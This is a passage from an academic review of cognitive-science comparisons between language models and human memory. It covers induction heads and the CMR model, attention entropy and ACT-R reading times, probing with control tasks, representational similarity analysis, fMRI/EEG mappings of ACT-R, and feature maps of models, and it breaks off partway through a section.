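Here $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is the context that word *i* brings, $\beta$ sets the speed of drift, and $\rho$ keeps the vector at length 1. CMR links each word to the context just before it. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7, which makes $\rho$ about 0.71, and every word brings a context unlike any other word's. A recalled word's own context is then present in the contexts linked to the next three words, with strengths of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.36, and absent from those linked to earlier words. This favours recalling later words next. Recalling a word can also bring back the context that preceded it, which favours the words on either side of it equally.

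*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) starts the comparison with language models, specifically their induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "light cat" occurred earlier and "light" appears again, an induction head gives most of its attention weight to "cat" and makes it a more likely next word.

One type of induction uses two heads in succession. The first finds the earlier copy of the current word and passes on its position. The second uses that position to find the following word. Ji-An and colleagues match the first head to CMR's step from a word to its stored context, and the second to the step from a context to a word. CMR stores its links in a matrix, and looking up word $f_k$ gives

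$$M f_k = \sum_i (f_i \cdot f_k)\, t_{i-1}$$

Retrieving a context from a word in the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model is attention without the softmax, with words as keys and contexts as values. The correspondence is incomplete because CMR updates its context one word at a time, while a language model can assign all positions at once. Ji-An and colleagues also say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models.

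Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, derive a similar match for an older kind of translation network, which reads and writes one word at a time and uses attention to consult its earlier states. In CMR, recalling a word brings back the one context linked to it. Which word comes to mind is random, with softmax probabilities, so the average context over all possible recalls is

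$$E[\text{context}] = \sum_i P(i)\, c_{i-1}$$

where $c_{i-1}$ is the context linked to word *i*. Attention has the same form, with the network's earlier states in place of the contexts. But the match holds only for the average. In any single recall, CMR brings back one context and attention delivers a mixture. The same averaging would turn ACT-R's retrieval of single chunks into attention, so the derivation does not favour CMR over ACT-R.

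### Do networks recall in a human order?

To compare behaviour, Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 language models a shuffled list of common words twice in a row. For each head, they averaged the attention scores by lag, the distance from the earlier copy of the current word, so that the word after that copy has a lag of +1. They then fitted CMR to each head's curve over lags from −5 to +5. Among the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The drift rates fitted to these heads were similar to those fitted to human recall.

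The bell-curve baseline may be weaker than it should be. The error measure divides by the variance of the scores. If that is the variance across lags, a flat line would score about 1. A very narrow bell curve can reproduce a lone peak at +1, so it should do much better than a flat line on an induction head, and the fitting procedure may have missed the best curve. CMR also fits some heads that peak at lag 0 and are not normally considered induction heads, so a good fit to CMR is not a reliable sign of human-like recall.

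The curves also show scores before the softmax, which greatly magnifies differences, turning a gap of 5 between two scores into a ratio of 148 to 1. Gradual, human-looking curves inside a head could therefore produce predictions that are not gradual.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, measured language models' predictions directly. They showed the models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each list word coming next. They averaged the results across 5,000 shuffles to remove effects of meaning. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma), each in a base version and one trained to follow instructions.

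Human recall falls off gradually on both sides of the last recalled word. Five of the eight models instead had a sharp peak at +1 and were nearly flat elsewhere, though some rose slightly towards the end of the list. The base version of Mistral peaked at the repeated word itself, and both versions of Llama were nearly flat throughout.

CMR can produce the sharp peak if $\beta$ is 1. The context then contains only the latest word, and each recalled word triggers the next. But this setting removes the gradual drift, which is how CMR explains the human pattern. A simple rule of "find the last copy and continue" would predict the behavior of the five models.

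Salvatore and Zhang found closer agreement with people, although they trained their network for the task. They fitted it separately to each of 171 people's recall sequences and tested it on other lists from the same people. It predicted three standard measures of recall better than CMR did, including where people start and how far they move between words. CMR predicted better when there was less training data. When they instead trained the network to recall as many words as possible, it learned to recall the list in order from the beginning. This is also the best strategy under CMR, and some of the best human performers use it.

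### Removing the heads

To test whether CMR-like heads help a model use context, Ji-An and colleagues disabled the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR. They measured use of context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, disabling these heads reduced that advantage more than disabling the same number of random heads. They caution that other heads can compensate, and that the disabled heads may matter because of some property unrelated to CMR. Earlier research had linked induction heads to the use of context. A sharper test would compare heads that are equally good at induction but differ in how well CMR fits them.

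Bajaj and colleagues disabled induction heads in order of strength. In the instruction-trained Qwen, the probability of the +1 word fell from 0.42% with one head disabled to 0.02% with 100 disabled. In Mistral it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Disabling random heads usually raised the probability. Disabling induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than disabling the same number throughout the network, so the heads responsible are spread widely. Bajaj and colleagues also had Llama and Qwen repeat lists of 14 letters, and disabling induction heads hurt performance more than disabling random ones.

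Disabling induction heads had an effect in the same direction in two related studies. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), disabling induction heads, about 5% of all heads, eliminated the preference for neighbouring words, while disabling other heads in the same layers had much less effect. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), disabling induction heads reduced the +1 probability more than disabling random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, though the median difference was only 0.0035 percentage points.

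These experiments show what induction heads do in a network, but showing that human memory has a mechanism with the same causal role also requires evidence from people. Salvatore and Zhang compare their network with patients who have amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe. These patients recall fewer words than healthy people and less often step back to the previous word. A network trained without attention also recalled fewer words, and it showed no tendency to step back at any stage of training. However, this result depended on the size of the network's hidden state, which Salvatore and Zhang liken to working memory. With 64 units, the network needed attention to recall well, but with 128 units it did equally well without it. They trained the two versions separately, so the comparison shows what attention adds during learning, not what happens when a trained network loses it.

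### Attention and reading times

Research on reading comes closer to ACT-R. ACT-R models of sentence comprehension implement cue-based retrieval, in which a verb prompts the reader to retrieve its subject from memory. In "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining", both "resident" and "warehouse" are subjects, so they compete when the reader reaches "was complaining". People read that verb more slowly than they do in a sentence where "warehouse" is not a subject.

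If attention works similarly, a word should take longer to read when the attention from it is spread over many earlier words. Researchers measure the spread with normalised entropy:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log_2 (i-1)} \sum_{j<i} a_j \log_2 a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the share of attention that goes from word *i* to earlier word *j*. With four earlier words, $H_i$ is 1 if they share the attention equally, and 0.12 if one gets 97% and the others 1% each.

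In *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) calculated this measure for two networks with 252 million parameters. One was an ordinary language model. The other, a Transformer Grammar, combines each completed phrase into a single vector, which later words attend to instead of the phrase's individual words. Yoshida and colleagues then used the entropies to predict how long 180 English speakers took to read each word of ten stories, controlling for word length, word frequency and surprisal (how unexpected a word is).

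Both entropies improved the predictions, raising the log-likelihood by 96.3 for the grammar-based network and 35.2 for the ordinary one. Each explained some variation that the other did not. The grammar-based network did better on verbs, and the ordinary one did better on possessive pronouns such as "her". An increase of one standard deviation in entropy predicted an extra 2.9 milliseconds of reading time with the grammar-based network and 1.8 with the ordinary one, against an average of 335 milliseconds.

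Treating phrases as units resembles ACT-R's use of chunks, but how much it contributes is uncertain. A version of the network that received the grammatical structure without combining phrases scored 86.3, and the full network scored 96.1 in the same analysis, but both scores varied considerably between training runs. Yoshida and colleagues also gave the networks the correct structure of every sentence in advance, whereas human readers have to work it out as they read.

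Attention entropy captures interference from competing words but not decay. When Yoshida and colleagues added a measure of the distance between related phrases, it contributed a separate 0.3 milliseconds per standard deviation, and the effect of entropy hardly changed. In ACT-R, interference and decay both affect activation and therefore retrieval time. The network takes no longer to run when its attention is spread out, so researchers have to assume the link from entropy to reading time. Predicting the same reading times with an ACT-R model would show whether entropy or ACT-R activation predicts them better, and whether the two explain the same delays.

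### Recognising studied pairs

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, tested the fan effect in GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. The model studied pairs of invented object and location names, then judged whether each test pair was old or new. The new pairs recombined names from the studied ones. Each name occurred in between 1 and 20 studied pairs, and the experiment included 9,800 test questions in total. For each question *q*, Cao and colleagues calculated

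$$a(q) = \ln \frac{P(\text{old} \mid q)}{P(\text{new} \mid q)}$$

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. ACT-R motivates this score, because the theory treats activation as log odds too. But Cao and colleagues did not fit ACT-R to the data, and the score is not a measurement of ACT-R activation inside the model.

| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs judged old | 97.0% | 98.8% |
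| Recombined pairs judged old | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Mean score, studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean score, recombined pairs | −4.7 | 0 |

Accuracy fell as fan increased, as it does in people, but the errors came from recombined pairs that seemed increasingly familiar, not from the weaker activation of studied pairs that ACT-R proposes. If the two names act as cues with a weight of one half each, raising the fan of both from 1 to 20 should lower the activation of a studied pair by $\ln 20$, or 3.0. The score for studied pairs instead rose by 1.7.

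Global-matching theories of memory predict this pattern. In these theories, familiarity is the total similarity between a test item and everything a person has studied. Each name in a recombined pair with a fan of 20 occurs in 20 studied pairs, so the total is high even though the combination is new. Cao and colleagues favour this explanation in their discussion, although they describe the results as closely aligned with ACT-R in their introduction. They plan to fit both theories to the scores and compare the fits.

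Experiments on people do not settle which theory is right about human memory. In one earlier experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as fan went from 1 to 4, but recognition of studied items did not change consistently. In another, raising fan from 1 to 2 increased false alarms from 3% to 7% but also lowered recognition of studied items from 98% to 90%, as ACT-R would predict.

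Familiarity may also have come from the test questions themselves, because all the questions in a run were part of one growing conversation. False alarms rose from 13% among the first 280 questions to 65% among the last. A name with a fan of 20 appears in about 20 times as many questions as a name with a fan of 1, so it was repeated more often during the test as well as during study. Asking each question in a fresh conversation that contains only the study list would separate the effect of study from the effect of earlier questions.

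## Testing whether hidden states track module variables

Comparing attention with theories of memory does not show whether a network represents ACT-R's own variables, such as the content of the goal buffer or the ACT-R activation of a fact. Researchers can look for these variables in the hidden states with probes or similarity comparisons. Both methods easily give above-chance results because module variables tend to change with the wording of a problem and the position of a word in it. Neuroscientists had a similar difficulty matching ACT-R to brain scans and made progress by testing mappings against each other.

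### The procedure

A correlational test has six steps:

1. Build an ACT-R model of a task and check that it predicts how people perform.
2. Give the same problems to the ACT-R model and to the network.
3. Record the module variables at each step of the ACT-R run, and the network's hidden states at each layer and token.
4. Decide which hidden states correspond to which ACT-R steps.
5. Fit a probe, or compute similarities, on some of the tasks.
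6. Evaluate the result on tasks that played no part in the fitting.

Stocco and colleagues recommend likelihood for the first step, partly because it puts response times and accuracies on a common scale. Researchers can estimate it by running a model repeatedly, even if the model is too complex to analyse mathematically.

In the tutorial model that recognises a sentence about a lawyer in a store, the retrieval buffer is empty until 0.824 seconds and then holds the matching fact. A researcher could put the studied sentences and the test sentence into a prompt and look in the hidden states for a symbol (which fact ACT-R retrieved) or a number (how active that fact was). ACT-R's noise makes runs on the same problem differ, so the researcher would average the numbers over many runs and use each buffer's most frequent content.

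In the last step, as with trace vectors, the held-out tasks should differ in content from the tasks used for fitting, because problems from the same task share a vocabulary.

### Is an ACT-R cycle a token or a layer?

In ACT-R, each production takes 50 milliseconds, but a language model's tokens and layers have no psychologically meaningful duration.

If one token corresponds to one cycle, most of a simulated reader's cycles would have no corresponding token. In the reading data that Yoshida and colleagues used, people took about 335 milliseconds per word, which is time for six productions at 50 milliseconds per cycle. If one layer corresponds to one cycle instead, every token would take 1.6 seconds in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. That is nearly five times as long as people spend on a word. Every token also passes through all 32 layers, however easy it is, whereas ACT-R retrieves a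 highly active fact faster than a less active one.

Researchers can match events in the ACT-R model to tokens in the network's input. For example, the goal buffer changes when a question arrives, so the last token of the question is a sensible place to look for the new goal. Researchers should choose these matches before they look at the hidden states. If they try ten matches and report the best, they need to correct for multiple comparisons.

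Another way is to compare summaries of the two processes. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, did this for 20 models in six domains. In one domain, people and models had to name the capital of a state or country. For Illinois the answer is Springfield, but Chicago is a tempting mistake. Hu and colleagues applied each model's output step to its intermediate layers, which gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. They measured how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer across these layers, and the layer from which it consistently preferred the right one.

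Models generally settled on the right answer later when a tempting alternative existed. In the capitals task, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B ranked the tempting city above the capital in its middle layers and below it in its later ones. The small GPT-2 ranked the tempting city higher throughout, while the large Llama 3.1 405B ranked the capital higher throughout.

Hu and colleagues then predicted people's accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements. The layer-by-layer measures often improved on predictions from the final layer alone, although many combinations of model and measure explained almost nothing. Hu and colleagues do not match particular layers to particular moments in human processing. A similar study with ACT-R could check whether a network settles latest on the questions with the slowest predicted retrievals. This test compares only the two orderings, so it doesn't require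 assigning a duration in milliseconds to each layer.

The layer that best predicts human effort also depends on the material. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) predicted this effort using surprisal computed from different layers. Earlier research had found that early layers work well for ordinary reading. Later layers did better for sentences with ambiguous grammar, but they still underestimated people's difficulty. A fixed rule that assigns each layer to a moment in reading would miss this difference.

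### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe predicts a number from a hidden state *h* as a weighted sum of its coordinates:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

When the variable is a symbol, the probe computes one such sum for each possible value and picks the value with the highest sum. Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that predict the variable best on the training examples.

High accuracy can mean that the hidden states represent the variable, or that the probe learned the task from less relevant information in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to estimate the second possibility. Their real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. The labels are arbitrary, so a probe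 can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy are no reason to prefer the network, since it could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

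Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

The method is still in use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the hidden states or the probe's own capacity.

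For a module variable, position may be a bigger problem than word identity. An ACT-R model often goes through its goals in the same order on every problem, so a probe could recover the goal from the step number alone. A similar problem arises in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning lets a model recover the right answer. Transplants from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe can get some accuracy from position alone.

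The study uses two controls. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For an ACT-R test, the equivalent control pairs the hidden states from one problem with the trace of a different problem, step by step. A probe that does equally well with the wrong trace has learned only the typical order of events.

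Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. It was the least selective probe in the study by this measure, but the most selective by a different test. The paper attributes this disagreement to the assumption behind control tasks that the network contains nothing that helps with random labels. Networks do represent which word they are processing, so a high control score can come from the network instead of the probe.

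Utilities and ACT-R activations are numbers, for which accuracy is not a natural measure. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) gives a version for numbers, called probe error reduction:

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{error on shuffled values}}$$

If a probe's utility estimates are off by 0.3 on average, and by 1.2 when it is trained on shuffled utilities, the PER is 0.75. A PER of 0 means that the probe does no better than when it is trained on shuffled utilities. Utilities tend to drift as an ACT-R model learns, so they should be shuffled among equivalent trials, such as the fifth trial of every run. Otherwise a probe could get a high PER by decoding the trial number.

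### When labels follow wording

Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational questions by the kind of thinking they require: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. These labels resemble module labels, since "Remember" suggests declarative memory. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained linear probes to predict the labels of 1,128 questions from four language models' hidden states at the last token of each question. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

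Simpler methods reach much of this accuracy without a language model. A classifier that counts words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, scored 73%, and one that uses sentence embeddings scored 62%. Questions at different levels tend to use different verbs, such as "define" for Remember and "justify" for Evaluate. Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that wording does not fully explain the result, given the remaining 17 points.

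But counts of single words are a weak summary of wording, because they usually ignore word order. In Qwen3-4B, the probe passed 90% at the second of 36 layers, where a network can already combine neighbouring words into phrases. A classifier trained on phrases would be a fairer baseline. Most of the probes' errors were between neighbouring levels, as one would expect if the models represented depth of thought. The exception, which points to wording, was that the probes confused Apply with Create, three levels apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that this is because both are often phrased as commands.

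They found no significant difference in question length between levels, although the p-value of 0.053 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They do not report a control task. One could assign each main verb a random level, so that every "explain" question might count as Create, and measure how well a probe learns the assignment. A better test would use questions whose main verb suggests the wrong level. For example, "List three ways to redesign this experiment" begins like a Remember question but requires invention. If a probe labelled such questions by what they require, wording would be a much weaker explanation for its accuracy.

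### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting a probe. It compares two descriptions of the same items by asking whether pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. The descriptions can have entirely different formats, for instance the slots of a chunk and a vector of 4,096 numbers. If $S^{\text{net}}_{ij}$ is the similarity of items *i* and *j* in the network and $S^{\text{mod}}_{ij}$ is their similarity in the module, the RSA score is the correlation over all pairs:

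$$r = \mathrm{corr}\left(\{S^{\text{net}}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{S^{\text{mod}}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

In this invented example, four prompts A, B, C and D each require a fact, and ACT-R gives these facts activations of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. The ACT-R similarity of two prompts is minus the difference between their facts' activations. The other two columns show the cosine between the prompts' hidden states and the share of words they have in common.

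| Pair | ACT-R similarity | Hidden-state cosine | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A, C | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A, D | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, C | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B, D | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C, D | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The correlation between the ACT-R column and the hidden-state column is 0.98. A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a correlation this high by reassigning the four activations to the four prompts in every possible way and recomputing the correlation each time. Of the 24 arrangements, only the true one reaches 0.98, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

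The test has to shuffle prompts, not pairs. Each prompt appears in three pairs, so the six similarities are not independent. Shuffling the similarities as if they were independent would give a p-value of 1/180, which exaggerates the evidence.

The correlation between the hidden states and the shared words is 0.95, and the same permutation test again gives 1/24. Both explanations fit better than chance, but they correlate with each other at 0.91, so these four prompts are not enough to distinguish them. A larger set would help only if it included some prompts with similar wording and different activations, and some with different wording and similar activations.

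### Word associations and hidden states

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used RSA to compare eight language models' word associations with the same models' hidden states. The link strengths $S_{ji}$ in ACT-R represent associations between words, although the paper did not use ACT-R.

They collected associations for 5,000 nouns in two ways. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun and 16 candidates and chose the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials per noun, each of the other nouns appeared once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model responded to each noun with five words of its own, 126 times per noun. They treated two nouns as similar if the model gave similar responses to them.

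Schiekiera and colleagues first subtracted the average hidden state from each word's hidden state. Hidden states tend to share a large common component, which could make nearly all words look alike without this step. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average they point in opposite directions.

The table gives the mean correlation between each source of similarities and the hidden states, averaged over models, layers and prompts.

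| Source of similarities | Mean RSA correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word embeddings | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The forced-choice correlation of 0.43 is well above the chance level of zero and the results for FastText and BERT, but the other models' hidden states do much better. Most of the structure that a model's choices reveal could therefore be common to language models in general.

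To measure what the choices add, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden-state similarities for words left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance on average, and adding both kinds of association raised this to 58.7%. This small gain is the part specific to the model. They note that their analysis is correlational, so it does not show that the hidden-state features cause the choices.

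The prompt also changed which layers agreed best with forced choice. Agreement peaked about 30% of the way through the network when the prompt focused on the word itself, and about 72% of the way through when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences. The location of a peak is therefore weak evidence that a particular layer performs a module's function.

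### Searching many layers and heads

A researcher who tests 32 layers at the usual 5% threshold has an 81% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Testing five module variables in every layer requires 160 tests, which would produce eight false positives on average.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 160 tests, the p-value must be below 0.0003. The four-prompt example cannot meet this threshold because its smallest possible p-value is 1/24. Six prompts allow only 720 arrangements, which is still too few, so a permutation test needs at least seven prompts.

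Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their tests are largely redundant. A permutation test can account for this. After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes the correlation for every layer, head and variable in the search and keeps only the highest. The highest correlation in the unshuffled data is significant if it exceeds 95% of these shuffled maxima. The researcher has to apply the same shuffle to all layers to preserve their similarity.

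Alternatively, the researcher can choose the best layer on some tasks and test only that layer on others, which avoids the correction and shows whether the location generalises. Either way, the search includes every way of matching steps to tokens, every prompt format and every type of probe the researcher tried.

### How ACT-R was matched to brain activity

Brain research has an advantage over research on language models because a simulated person and a real one can be compared on the same timescale. It also has a strong reason to examine internal activity, because behaviour alone may not show which steps produced it. *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* (Borst, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes a multitasking model that gives 20 responses per trial. A model with completely different intervening steps would predict the same behaviour if it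 gave the same responses at the same times.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise slowly and peak about five seconds after neural activity. To predict this signal, researchers describe each ACT-R module as on or off at each moment and add up the delayed responses:

$$\text{signal}(t) = \sum_{s \le t} D(s)\, h(t - s)$$

Here $D(s)$ is 1 if the module was active at time *s* and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the typical blood response to a brief burst of activity.

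An ACT-R model can predict opposite changes in signal for different modules. In harder versions of the multitasking experiment, the model makes the same number of key presses over a longer time, so the predicted signal for the manual module falls. The predicted signal for the imaginal module rises because the model has more partial results to keep track of. Overall difficulty could not explain both changes. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* describes a stricter approach, in which researchers generate such predictions from the model before running the experiment.

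The original mapping from modules to brain regions came from reading the literature, which leaves room for subjective choices. Borst and colleagues built a new mapping from the regions whose activity best matched each module across five earlier experiments, then tested both mappings on two new experiments. The new mapping did at least as well as the old. The two mappings place declarative memory within about a centimetre of each other but the visual module about four centimetres apart, so quite different locations can fit brain data reasonably well.

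Another problem was that declarative memory and the imaginal module both correlated with activity around the inferior frontal gyrus, at the side of the frontal lobe. Testing each module against zero would have assigned both to this region, so the researchers looked for places where one module explained more of the variance than the other. This comparison placed declarative memory near the inferior frontal gyrus and the imaginal module around the intraparietal sulcus, further back.

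Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp with millisecond timing. *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* compares the timing of peaks in ACT-R's buffers with peaks in components of the EEG. Preuss, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *How to Match Cognitive Model Predictions With EEG Data*, use a regression on processed module activity and clusters of EEG components. Their method is generalised least squares, which in its standard form estimates

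$$\hat\beta = (X^\top \Sigma^{-1} X)^{-1} X^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$$

where *X* is the predicted activity, *y* is the recorded activity, and $\Sigma$ describes how the errors at different moments vary and relate to each other. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors are independent and equally variable.

The assumption that samples are independent fails badly for brain recordings, because each moment resembles the one before. If two unrelated signals both correlate at 0.9 with their own previous values, 1,000 samples contain about as much information on their relationship as 105 independent ones. Preuss and colleagues applied the method to a task in which people mentally transform objects in space. They found parietal areas that earlier studies had linked to spatial thinking, and confirmed known associations between ACT-R and brain areas. Successive tokens in a text depend on each other in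 a similar way, so a regression of hidden states on module variables needs the same kind of correction.

### The Common Model against rival wirings

A 2021 study by Andrea Stocco and others tested the Common Model of Cognition on brain recordings from people doing a range of tasks, and the model fitted better than several alternatives. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022) describe this result in *The Structured Mind at Rest* and extend the test to 168 people lying in a scanner without a task. Both studies assign the model's five components to brain regions, such as prefrontal cortex for working memory and the basal ganglia for procedural memory.

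The method, dynamic causal modelling, treats the change in each region's activity as a combination of influences:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ay + Cx$$

where *y* is the activity of the five regions, *A* contains the strengths of the connections between them, and *C* contains the effects of outside inputs *x*. An architecture determines which connections in *A* can differ from zero. Sibert and colleagues compared the Common Model's connections with six other wirings of the same regions. In three of these, every signal passes through a single hub, which is working memory, procedural memory or long-term memory. In the other three, signals move through a hierarchy from perception to action.

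The Common Model fit the data better than every alternative in comparisons that penalized extra connections. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another, all exceeded $10^{250}$. They are this large because the evidence is multiplied across people. With 168 people, an average factor of about 31 per person is enough to reach $10^{250}$. A second analysis, which allowed the best architecture to differ between people, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people than any other architecture. This is still strong support, and it is more informative than the Bayes factors if people's brains differ.

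The comparison tests only how the regions are connected. All seven candidates use the same regions, so a win for the Common Model cannot show that the basal ganglia are procedural memory. None of the rivals is a complete architecture such as ACT-R or Soar. The closest rival has working memory as its hub and differs from the Common Model mainly in lacking a direct link between perception and action.

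Sibert and colleagues also defined their regions from a database of thousands of published scans rather than from resting activity. Defining them from resting activity would have been what neuroscientists call double-dipping, because it would have given the architecture an unfair advantage in explaining that activity. The equivalent mistake in a language model would be to select the attention heads that correlate best with ACT-R activation and then report that correlation as the result.

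Comparing seven wirings could still miss a better one outside that set. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, therefore tested every possible connection between the five components in recordings from 200 people. They used Granger causality, which adds a link from region *x* to region *y* if the pasts of *x* and *y* together predict *y* better than the past of *y* alone. The resulting network shares many connections with the Common Model, even though the analysis did not assume the Common Model's wiring.

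### Choosing rivals for a hidden-state test

A match between hidden states and a module variable should likewise be stronger than matches with alternatives that could plausibly explain it. For a buffer's content, these alternatives include the words of the prompt and the position of the token. For ACT-R activation, they include word frequency and surprisal. The hidden states of an untrained network show how much of the match comes from the network's design alone, and those of other trained networks show how much is common to language models. Researchers can fit the alternatives first and then measure how much adding the module variable improves predictions on held-out tasks.

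Variables from other theories are harder to rule out. In the fan experiment with GPT-4.1, a higher fan should lower a studied pair's ACT-R activation but raise its familiarity in global-matching theories. A probe could not tell them apart, because it can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of its weights. An experiment would have to change the two separately. Adding pairs whose names resemble the tested names without matching them would raise the total similarity used in global matching but leave the fan in standard ACT-R unchanged. If the hidden states of an open-weight model shifted with those additions, and a familiarity probe trained on other lists predicted the shift, global matching would better describe what the model represents.

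## Maps of language models by cognitive function

Researchers can also look for cognitive organisation in a language model without running an architecture such as ACT-R. They measure which parts of the network matter for which tasks, group the parts, and give each group a name such as "fact retrieval" or "social reasoning". Most of these names refer to a topic or a kind of task, whereas each ACT-R module serves many topics and tasks. For example, a person uses the same declarative memory to recall a sum, a capital city and a friend's birthday. Good causal evidence supports some of the groupings, but so far none of the maps translates into the five parts of the Common Model.

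### From features to labelled parcels

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the most detailed of these maps in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. There are 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total.

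Sun and colleagues recorded the features on answers from many benchmark datasets and averaged them over each sentence. They dropped features that were rarely active, then discarded the less selective half of the rest. Their measure of selectivity is

$$G(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mean}(|x|)^2}{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)}$$

where *x* lists a feature's activity across sentences. A feature that is equally active in every sentence scores 0. One that is equally active in a tenth of the sentences and silent in the others scores 0.9. This filter favours specialists, so it could remove a component that every task uses, as every ACT-R model uses the procedural module.

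The next step groups the remaining features into parcels, a term from brain mapping. Each feature joins the parcel with the lowest cost:

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01\, d_{jp}$$

Here $z_j$ describes how feature *j* responds across sentences, $\mu_p$ is the average for parcel *p*, and $d_{jp}$ is the average number of layers between the feature and the parcel's current members. A parcel is therefore a set of features that respond to similar material, and it can span several layers.

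A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then wrote a name and description for each parcel from its keywords and the examples that activated it most. The names include "Country Identification", "Contradiction Analysis" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation". To check the descriptions, Sun and colleagues used them to predict which parcels would be most active on held-out datasets. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.17 for the best baseline) and 0.21 in Gemma 2 9B (0.15 for the best baseline). The descriptions are informative, but a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only 7% of the variance.

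Finally, Sun and colleagues linked the parcels to 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, which they had collected from 5,683 papers on language models. The strength of a link is

$$M(c,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z(R_c(p)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, z(Q_c(p))$$

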